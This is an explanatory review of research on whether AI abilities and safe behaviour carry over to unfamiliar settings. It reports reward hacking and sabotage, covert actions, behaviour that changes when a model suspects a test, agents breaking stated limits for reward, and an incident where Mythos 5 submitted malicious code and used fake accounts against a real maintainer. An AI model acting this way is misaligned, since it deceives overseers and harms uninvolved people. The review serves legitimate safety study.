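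These results are strong evidence against the strong version of the limit view, in which the permanent obstacle is learning new puzzles or games quickly. Defenders of the limit view can still propose a different obstacle. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks, and regards the robustness of its new abilities as the key unknown. He may be right, but he is predicting problems with different tasks from the ones that models were failing in March.

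### What the Riemann proof refutes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it correct the next day.

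This result, like the solution to an open problem that OpenAI's model found in May, counts against the claim that models can only repeat known solutions. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so it also refutes any form of the strong version which holds that top-level research needs a kind of thinking models can't contribute to. It doesn't show what a model can do without human direction, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

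It also leaves everyday reliability open, partly because a proof needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt at a difficult step has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a checker such as Lean, which Claude used, rejects every wrong attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3 per cent. Most office work has no such checker, and someone who asks the same model once, with no way to check the answer, still gets a right answer only 1 per cent of the time.

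A problem can also be hard without its conditions being unfamiliar. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the Riemann hypothesis is a new input x under the usual conditions w of mathematics, which a great deal of training text covers. A model might do brilliant mathematics under those conditions and still make mistakes when someone changes a convention. GPT-6 Astra outplayed most people on ARC-AGI-3 but miscounted the objects in more than half of the deliberately hard trick pictures described earlier.

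According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers think that recent proofs and success on ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration. If so, the two are not independent signs of general capability. Both are strong evidence about problems with a clear goal and reliable feedback. Both are also compatible with the middle version of the limit view, which holds that performance will stay less reliable in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones.

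### Longer and messier work

METR's time horizons record progress more broadly, and on tasks closer to real work. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

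From 2019, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and progress has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, put the doubling time after 2023 at 131 days. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

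The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

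The trend on METR's tasks hasn't flattened as the tasks have got longer. One might expect it to flatten if skill tied to familiar conditions were about to halt progress, because long tasks have more room for something unexpected. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can score, and reinforcement learning is also easiest on this sort of work.

There is good evidence that AI agents perform worse on messier work, but much weaker evidence that they improve more slowly on it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR rated tasks for features such as changing circumstances and unclear feedback. Models scored lower on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. Even the messier tasks were tidy by the standards of most jobs. METR also found that agents' performance fell substantially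 when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It later found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different time horizons.

The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By these results, models are currently worse at such work than at coding, but a single round of scores can't show whether they are also improving at it more slowly.

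### Agents that keep to an old task

An agent can have all the skills a new task requires and still carry on with something else. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (June 2026, revised October), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested how far the stated task controls what an agent does in three simulated environments: a household, a science laboratory and an online shop.

In one experiment, researchers trained small open models to imitate recorded runs. They then took a moment from a run and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. For example, the recorded action might select a blue product when the new task is to select a red one. As training went on, models in most settings became more likely to repeat the recorded action, and their attention shifted from the words of the task to what was currently in front of them. One model, trained to restate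 its task before acting, correctly wrote that it should put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

The researchers did not run this replacement test on frontier models. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models by replacing the task with "xxxx" and leaving everything else in place, including the history of earlier actions. The models could act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81 per cent of its responses in the household, 37 per cent in the laboratory and 95 per cent in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step and 29 per cent when it did not.

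Not all of these actions were mistakes, because opening a cupboard might serve many goals. But in the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 responses, and another model labelled 920 of those as acknowledging that the requirements were missing and then taking an action that depended on them. The experiment shows that context can be enough to keep a frontier agent acting when it has no usable instruction, but not that the agent would ignore a clear new one.

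This kind of failure invalidates the 20-step calculation, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal can carry out every step competently and still fail the task. A test of its skills under changed conditions would not detect the problem. Liu and colleagues also found that training can reduce such failures. With an added penalty that applies when a model's recorded response becomes too predictable under a different task, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 48 per cent of episodes from task types outside its training, compared with 43 per cent after ordinary training.

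### A discount, a delay or neither

A forecaster can use a gap to lower expected accuracy if the test uses the same model, tools and thinking time as the actual work, and if the altered cases resemble the unfamiliar ones in that work. Since q, the share of unfamiliar cases, is rarely known, it is better to try a range. With a gap of 38 points, a q between 1 and 10 per cent lowers expected accuracy by 0.4 to 3.8 points. For long tasks, the forecaster also needs to know how often the agent detects its own mistakes in the unfamiliar cases.

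Forecasters need rates of progress to convert a gap into a delay. Suppose a model's time horizon on messy work is a tenth of its horizon on tidy work, and both double every 3.6 months. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so messy work is about 12 months behind. If the horizon on messy work doubled only every seven months, it would take about 23 months to reach today's level on tidy work, and the gap would keep growing. Forecasters cannot choose between these two forecasts from the size of the gap alone. Frontier models took about 18 months to go from 3 per cent to over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and six months to go from under 1 per cent to 63 per cent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. Both benchmarks offered prizes and automatic scoring, so progress may well be slower on work that attracts less effort.

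Some gaps do not help forecast general capability. GPT-4's 2023 results in base 9 are no reason to discount a 2026 agent that can run code, and the March scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly reflected discarded memory. A gap in arithmetic also does not help predict whether an agent will design a useful experiment or notice that its task has changed. For work like that, a few dozen trials on a sample of the actual cases, judged by someone competent, would be a better guide than any counterfactual test now available.

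## Why safe behaviour might transfer less well than ability

Forecasts of what agents can do do not cover how they will behave while doing it. Much safety training uses conversations. If a model's skill at addition can depend on the numbers being in base 10, its learned safety behaviours might depend on the kind of conversation it was trained on. Some researchers expect safe behaviour to transfer less well than ability, and others expect the reverse.

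### The analogy and its limits

In this analogy, the default condition is the kind of conversation that developers use in safety training. The changed condition is an unfamiliar setting with the same morally relevant facts. The gap is the difference in safe conduct:

safety gap = share of cases handled safely in familiar conversations − share handled safely in the unfamiliar setting

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help read a colleague's email without permission, and the chatbot refuses. The same model then works as an office agent with an administrator's password. It has to find a time for a meeting, and the quickest way is to open a colleague's mailbox. The colleague has not agreed in either case, but only the first request sounds harmful. If the model refuses in 98 of 100 such conversations and leaves the mailbox alone in 70 of 100 such office tasks, the safety gap is 28 percentage points.

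*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions behind the hope that there will be no such gap. The first is that good behaviour carries over from training to real-world situations, and the second is that it carries over when developers give the model a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The office example depends on both assumptions.

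The analogy between conduct and arithmetic is imperfect. The rules of base 9 determine the right answer, but people have to judge whether two settings share the same morally relevant facts. For example, an agent can delete files itself, while a chatbot only explains how to delete them, and that difference may matter morally. A model can also show no gap by refusing everything, so a fair test needs matching cases in which the colleague has given permission. And a model may act unsafely because it has misunderstood the situation. A comprehension check can help here too, such as asking the model separately whether opening the mailbox would invade anyone's privacy.

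Developers use similar methods to train skills and safe behaviour, so it is reasonable to check whether safe behaviour also weakens in unfamiliar settings. The size of any drop depends on how aims differ from skills.

### Feedback on skills and on aims

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well far outside the settings they were trained in, but that their alignment (having the aims people intended) will not carry over. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, explains why this might happen.

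According to the essay, almost any training makes a model more capable, even training that goes wrong. If developers mean to train a model on weather data but load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still learns something useful. Mistakes matter more in safety training. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model learns to flatter, and the rest of its training may never correct this. Developers also have to design safety examples, so these cover far fewer settings than the text, code and problems that build general ability.

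The essay also argues that contact with reality corrects a model's mistakes of skill but not its mistakes of aim. Suppose a model has wrongly learned to start the answer to every logarithm with a 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error. Now suppose training meant to make a model nice has also given it a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. Acting on that desire doesn't make any calculation fail. The model might decide to suppress the desire, but that decision would depend on its other desires.

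The interpreter exposed the Brainfuck agents' errors, but the office agent gets a misleading signal because opening the mailbox works and the meeting gets scheduled. When an unsafe action succeeds at the task, feedback about the task may even reinforce it.

This argument is weaker where people supervise the agent closely, because colleagues complain, intrusions show up in access logs, and developers can retrain the model. The Goodfire essay grants that a model could want to have the values its trainers intended, and so have a reason to correct its own aims, but training would first have to instil that desire. A review of the dispute, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous and how closely supervised AI systems will be.

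### An agent that kept its skill and pursued the wrong target

The best-known demonstration that an agent can keep its abilities in a new setting but pursue the wrong aim comes from the video game CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few routes. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

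The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction exact, they take a record τ of what the agent did in the new environment and compare two probabilities:

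p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over devices d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

A device here is a fixed way of behaving that does not aim at any goal, and η is the prior weight given to each goal or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward and p_agent(τ) is, on average, larger than p_device(τ). The agent then behaves more as if it were pursuing a goal than as if it had none, but the goal is not the intended one.

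They give two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy, another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Safety training could easily meet both. "Avoid causing harm" and "refuse messages that sound like harmful requests" mostly lead to the same answers in conversations, but they diverge in the office task because no message there sounds harmful.

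A success rate can understate this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5 per cent of the time. The researchers think even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Similarly, an agent may leave mailboxes alone in most tasks only because it has no use for them. A safety test therefore needs to measure how often an agent with no concern for privacy would open one.

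When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. A little variety in training can therefore protect against many unseen cases, provided that developers know what to vary. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had created the flaw themselves. In another of their experiments, which needed more variety, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

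### When the safe way of doing a task is harder to learn

Safe behaviour might also transfer badly because it is more complicated to learn. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, compare two mappings, one from a task to a good way of doing it and the other from a task to a way that is both good and safe. If a small change in the task calls for a large change in the safe method, examples from some tasks are a poor guide to others. They measure this sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in a mapping's output to the change in its input.

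Their theory covers a standard problem in control engineering. In one dimension, a state x, such as a room's deviation from its target temperature, changes like this:

next x = a × x + b × u + d × w

Here u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance, such as a draught. The controller is designed to keep the sum of q × x² + r × u² over time low, where q is the weight on deviations and r is the weight on actions. Each value of q is a different task, and the best controller for that task multiplies the current deviation by a number K(q).

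An "unsafe" controller minimises the average cost when disturbances are random. A "safe" one minimises the cost in the worst case, for disturbances of limited total size. Suppose a = 0.1, so that nine tenths of any deviation disappears by itself at each step, and b and r are both 1. For small q, the formulas in the paper then give:

K_safe = −q / (1 − a)

K_unsafe ≈ −a × q / (1 − a²)

| Task | Unsafe controller | Safe controller |
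|---|---|---|
| q = 0.02 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| q = 0.08 | −0.007 | −0.089 |
| Change between the tasks | 0.005 | 0.067 |

The same change of task alters the safe controller about twelve times as much as the unsafe one. The unsafe controller needs to make only small corrections, because deviations mostly fade and each draught is as likely to cancel the last one as to add to it. The safe controller must withstand a draught that keeps blowing in one direction, so how strongly it should react depends much more on how heavily the task penalises deviations.

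For the general problem with many dimensions, Slutzky and colleagues prove under certain conditions that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

A, B and R are the matrix versions of a, b and r, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, α is 1 and the factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, although the true ratio is 11. With a = 0.2, the factor drops to 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe mapping is more sensitive. In the researchers' simulations of random systems, the safe mapping was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem didn't guarantee this.

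They then trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher on some tasks and measured how far the agents departed from that teacher on other tasks. Besides the control problem, they used a simulated quadcopter that had to reach a given position and a language-model agent that entered customer records through a web page. In the customer-records task, for example, the safe teacher would warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing.

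| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Control problem | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

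The scales differ between settings, so results can only be compared within a setting. In each setting, the agents imitated the safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher much less well than the unsafe one. For customer records, the error rose by 57 per cent with the safe teacher and by 7 per cent with the unsafe one.

That last result is the most relevant to language models, but it comes from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters that imitated GPT-5.2. The error measures distance from the teacher's output, not how often the agent did something dangerous. "Safety" in these experiments means avoiding forbidden states and handling problems, which is closer to skill than to honesty or restraint. The result therefore resembles the added-difficulty account of counterfactual gaps. If the safe way of doing a task is only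 harder to learn, more capable models may learn it.

The theory also doesn't apply equally to all safety rules. A rule that requires the same behaviour for every task, such as "never reveal a password", has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The theory matters most when safe behaviour depends on details, such as which mailboxes an agent may open. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* makes a good case that such behaviour can be harder to learn than the task itself. Its suggestion that current training methods may be inadequate needs evidence from much larger models.

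### Narrow training that spreads widely

Safe behaviour may transfer well because the text a model is trained on before safety training is full of stories, arguments and advice about harm and honesty. Safety training may therefore only need to select one of the many characters the model can already imitate, rather than teach these concepts. This theory is known as the persona selection model. If the selected character is honest, the model may be honest in settings that safety training never covered.

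There is striking evidence that harmful dispositions can spread this way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and also found it after training on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini. The only training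 signal was a score, which carries much less information than a worked example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already in the model.

They looked for it by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had become more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening the feature in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

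Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was more common in larger models and appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping earlier often prevented it. A single bad character also doesn't explain all of the resulting behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tend to give harmful recommendations. It describes the reason for such broad effects as still contested.

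Good dispositions might spread too, which would be encouraging for safety training. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to be helpful and never refuse, then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. For some copies the harmful requests covered many categories, and for others only harassment or only illegal acts. The safe answers followed one of four written constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue or subordination to humans.

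The narrowly trained models became safer on a general benchmark and in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. How far the improvement spread depended on the constitution, and the best constitution after broad training was not always the best after narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues propose that an ethical outlook carries over well when the original training text contains a coherent version of it. If they are right, developers should choose between outlooks partly by how well each one carries over to situations unlike the training examples.

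These experiments mostly changed the topic but kept the question-and-answer format. A model that learns from harassment cases to refuse requests about weapons has generalised to a very different subject, but it is still refusing a request in a conversation. The office agent faces the opposite change, a familiar kind of wrongdoing in an unfamiliar form. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports OpenAI's experiments with documents about aligned AI. The effects appeared in settings close to the training material but faded in more realistic chats and agent tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), however, reports that safety training for agents carried over to new wordings and scopes of permission.

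Emergent misalignment also suggests that safe dispositions are easy to overwrite. In fine-tuning experiments by Wang and colleagues, earlier safety training made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became, although it gave some protection under reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained from the start on text about well-behaved AI were just as susceptible. The misalignment caused by insecure code was also easy to repair, since 200 good examples fully suppressed it, so a disposition can spread widely and still be unstable.

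Selection can also go wrong more subtly. Suppose a model can already imitate one character who is always careful and another who is careful only when a conversation looks like a test. Safety training that consists of conversations that look like tests rewards both equally. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) develops this idea of training as a choice among conditional behaviours, and shows that the result can resemble deliberate deception even if the model plans nothing. Training on reasons as well as examples may help, as it improved generalisation in the toy models of *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026).

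### Whether greater ability helps

A more capable model is better at working out what a new situation involves. A weak agent might treat the mailbox as just another source of calendar data, while a stronger one would recognise that it holds private letters. If a lack of understanding causes most unsafe conduct, the safety gap should shrink as models improve, as many counterfactual gaps have.

This helps only if the model has the right aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using two components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Better predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the evaluation is biased, better predictions can make behaviour worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively. For example, a CoinRun agent with better reflexes would still miss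 the coin and would reach the wall sooner.

Optimists and pessimists are therefore partly answering different questions. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* gives the optimistic argument that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient or harmless can apply it in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether the AI has that motivation. Both could be right, since an AI with a real concern for privacy would probably extend it to mailboxes, unlike an AI with only a habit of refusing suspicious messages.

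### Observations that would favour each side

A useful experiment would test each model on three versions of the same unfamiliar setting: a harmless task, a task with an unsafe shortcut, and a direct question about whether the shortcut would be wrong. If a model completes 95 per cent of the harmless tasks and answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly, but takes the shortcut in 30 per cent of the tasks that offer one, its ability and understanding have transferred but its restraint has not, as the pessimists predict. If a model instead takes the shortcut mainly in cases where it also gets the question wrong, the problem is its understanding, and greater ability should help.

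Trends across generations of models would be more informative than a single result. On the optimistic view, unsafe shortcuts should become rarer as models get better at recognising them. If recognition approached 100 per cent while the rate of shortcuts stayed the same or rose, that would be evidence against this view.

The amount of extra training needed to correct unsafe behaviour would also help show how general a model's disposition to act safely is. If a few hundred examples from one kind of agent task made a model safer in many others, much as placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels improved behaviour in other levels of CoinRun, that would support the idea that training selects a general disposition. If every new kind of tool or workplace needed its own safety examples, the disposition would look specific to its training conditions. The theory of Slutzky and colleagues also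 predicts that the gap should be small for fixed prohibitions and large where the safe action depends on the details of the task. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents both kinds of rule.

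## What tests show about safety training in unfamiliar settings

### From conversation to agent work

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as sabotage. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

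The experiment shows that such a gap can arise, but not how common it is, since the researchers had set out to make the model misbehave. They also found ways to prevent the gap, such as making the safety training more varied or telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable there. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat, but the misconduct no longer spread beyond the cheating, so the effect depended on what the prompt implied about cheating as well as on the cheating itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up this work outside a company's production training.

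Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* that an agent may write a refusal and still carry out the forbidden action in the same response. A test that checks only the text would count that response as safe.

### To new scenarios, and the problem of test awareness

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models to consult a written set of principles against covert actions before acting. A model takes a covert action when it deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. The researchers then tested the models for covert actions on 26 evaluations that differed from the training scenarios.

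| Model | Covert actions before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.7 | 0.3 |

Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in new scenarios, as one would expect if training had instilled a general disposition to avoid them. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to include this suspicion and more common when they removed it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

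This confound affects nearly all tests of conduct. If s is the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, then:

observed misconduct = s × misconduct when it suspects a test + (1 − s) × misconduct when it does not

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 10 per cent of test cases, it will misbehave in 18 per cent of them. A successor with the same dispositions that suspects a test in 90 per cent of test cases will misbehave in only 2 per cent. In ordinary use, where signs of a test are rare, both models would misbehave in nearly 20 per cent of similar cases.

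Schoen and colleagues edit the model's written reasoning to change its suspicion that it is being tested, while keeping the task the same. This makes their method stronger than counting how often a model mentions tests, but it can't detect a suspicion that the model never writes down.

### To new permissions and new kinds of task

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* reports no check for test awareness, but it changes the setting in more controlled steps. The researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model workplace tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any way of keeping it. In one task, an agent had to complete computing jobs within a limit on requests to an outside service, but the software did not enforce the limit. One copy of the model earned reward only for its work, while another also lost a fixed amount in any run where it broke a rule. The instructions always stated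 the rules.

The table shows how often each version broke at least one rule. In the first four rows, training covered two kinds of task with limited resources. In the last row, it covered only repairing software and publishing honest test results.

| What the test changed | Before training (%) | Trained on work alone (%) | Trained with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of a kind used in training | 27 | 75 | 8 |
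| A separate limit for each account | 34 | 81 | 16 |
| Rules about evidence that change during the task | 33 | 47 | 11 |
| Changing evidence rules and changing permissions together | 58 | 55 | 44 |
| From software repair to spending limits | 63 | 74 | 63 |

The penalty also worked well for a new form of permission and for rules about evidence, which the training tasks had not included. It helped much less when the two kinds of requirement changed together. Every agent in that test completed the whole task, so the violations did not come from an inability to do it.

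In the last test, little of the penalty training's effect carried over, and the penalised agent showed no general habit of keeping within limits. It broke a rule in 39 of 62 runs, as often as the untrained model. But it committed 17 violations that earned more than honest work could, compared with 20 for the untrained model and 28 for the agent trained only on work.

On software repair, the penalised agent broke no rule in 48 runs, so the raw safety gap between the two tasks is 63 points. Most of this gap comes from the tasks themselves, because the spending task led to more rule-breaking even before safety training. The untrained model broke a rule in only 1 of 48 software-repair runs, and its gap was already about 61 points. Researchers who compare a familiar setting with an unfamiliar one can easily mistake such a difference for a failure of transfer if they have no untrained model for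 reference.

The study also guards well against counting an agent as safe just because it does little. Each restricted problem was paired with one that involved the same work but had a higher limit. In the test with separate account limits, the penalised agent used the extra allowance without breaking the rules in 94 of 96 runs, compared with 60 of 96 before training. It had learned to respond to the limit it was given, at least on tasks close to its training. An experiment with one small model can't show whether a larger one would generalise more widely or find subtler ways round the rules.

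### From one agent to a team

A developer may test an agent alone and then deploy several copies as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

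No program could both catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average cost per patient would be $1,445 even if the program treated no one unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to choose between patients' safety and the budget. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught.

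In the teams, one agent managed the project and eight others each wrote part of the program. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

| Model | Team minus single agent, sepsis (points) |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. This does not fit the pattern one might infer from the table, that more capable models make less safe teams. A small gap on one task is evidently a poor guide to the gap on another, even for the same model.

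Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they did. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

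This is weaker evidence about the agents' values than it first appears, because an agent that never runs the whole program will miss an ordinary bug as well as a dangerous one. To separate poor coordination from reduced concern for safety, researchers could plant a harmless fault that also appears only in the complete program and check whether teams miss it just as often. The remedies tested in the study suggest that organisation matters a good deal. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but giving one agent authority over the safety of the whole system raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team, and adding a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 32.

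Test awareness is less of a concern in this comparison because the single agent and the team received the same task and data. It would distort the result only if one suspected a test more than the other. This might happen because the single agent sees both impossible targets at once, while a team member may see only its own module.

### A replay of a real incident

The experiments above began with invented tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started from a real case. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models a security challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests used deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software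 project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the challenge. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

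During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If it believed this, the failure might have been a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers stopped the run just before the malicious submission and edited the summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from every version, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

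In a separate copy of the situation, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it still continued the attack, including in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. Continuing the attack here includes preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action.

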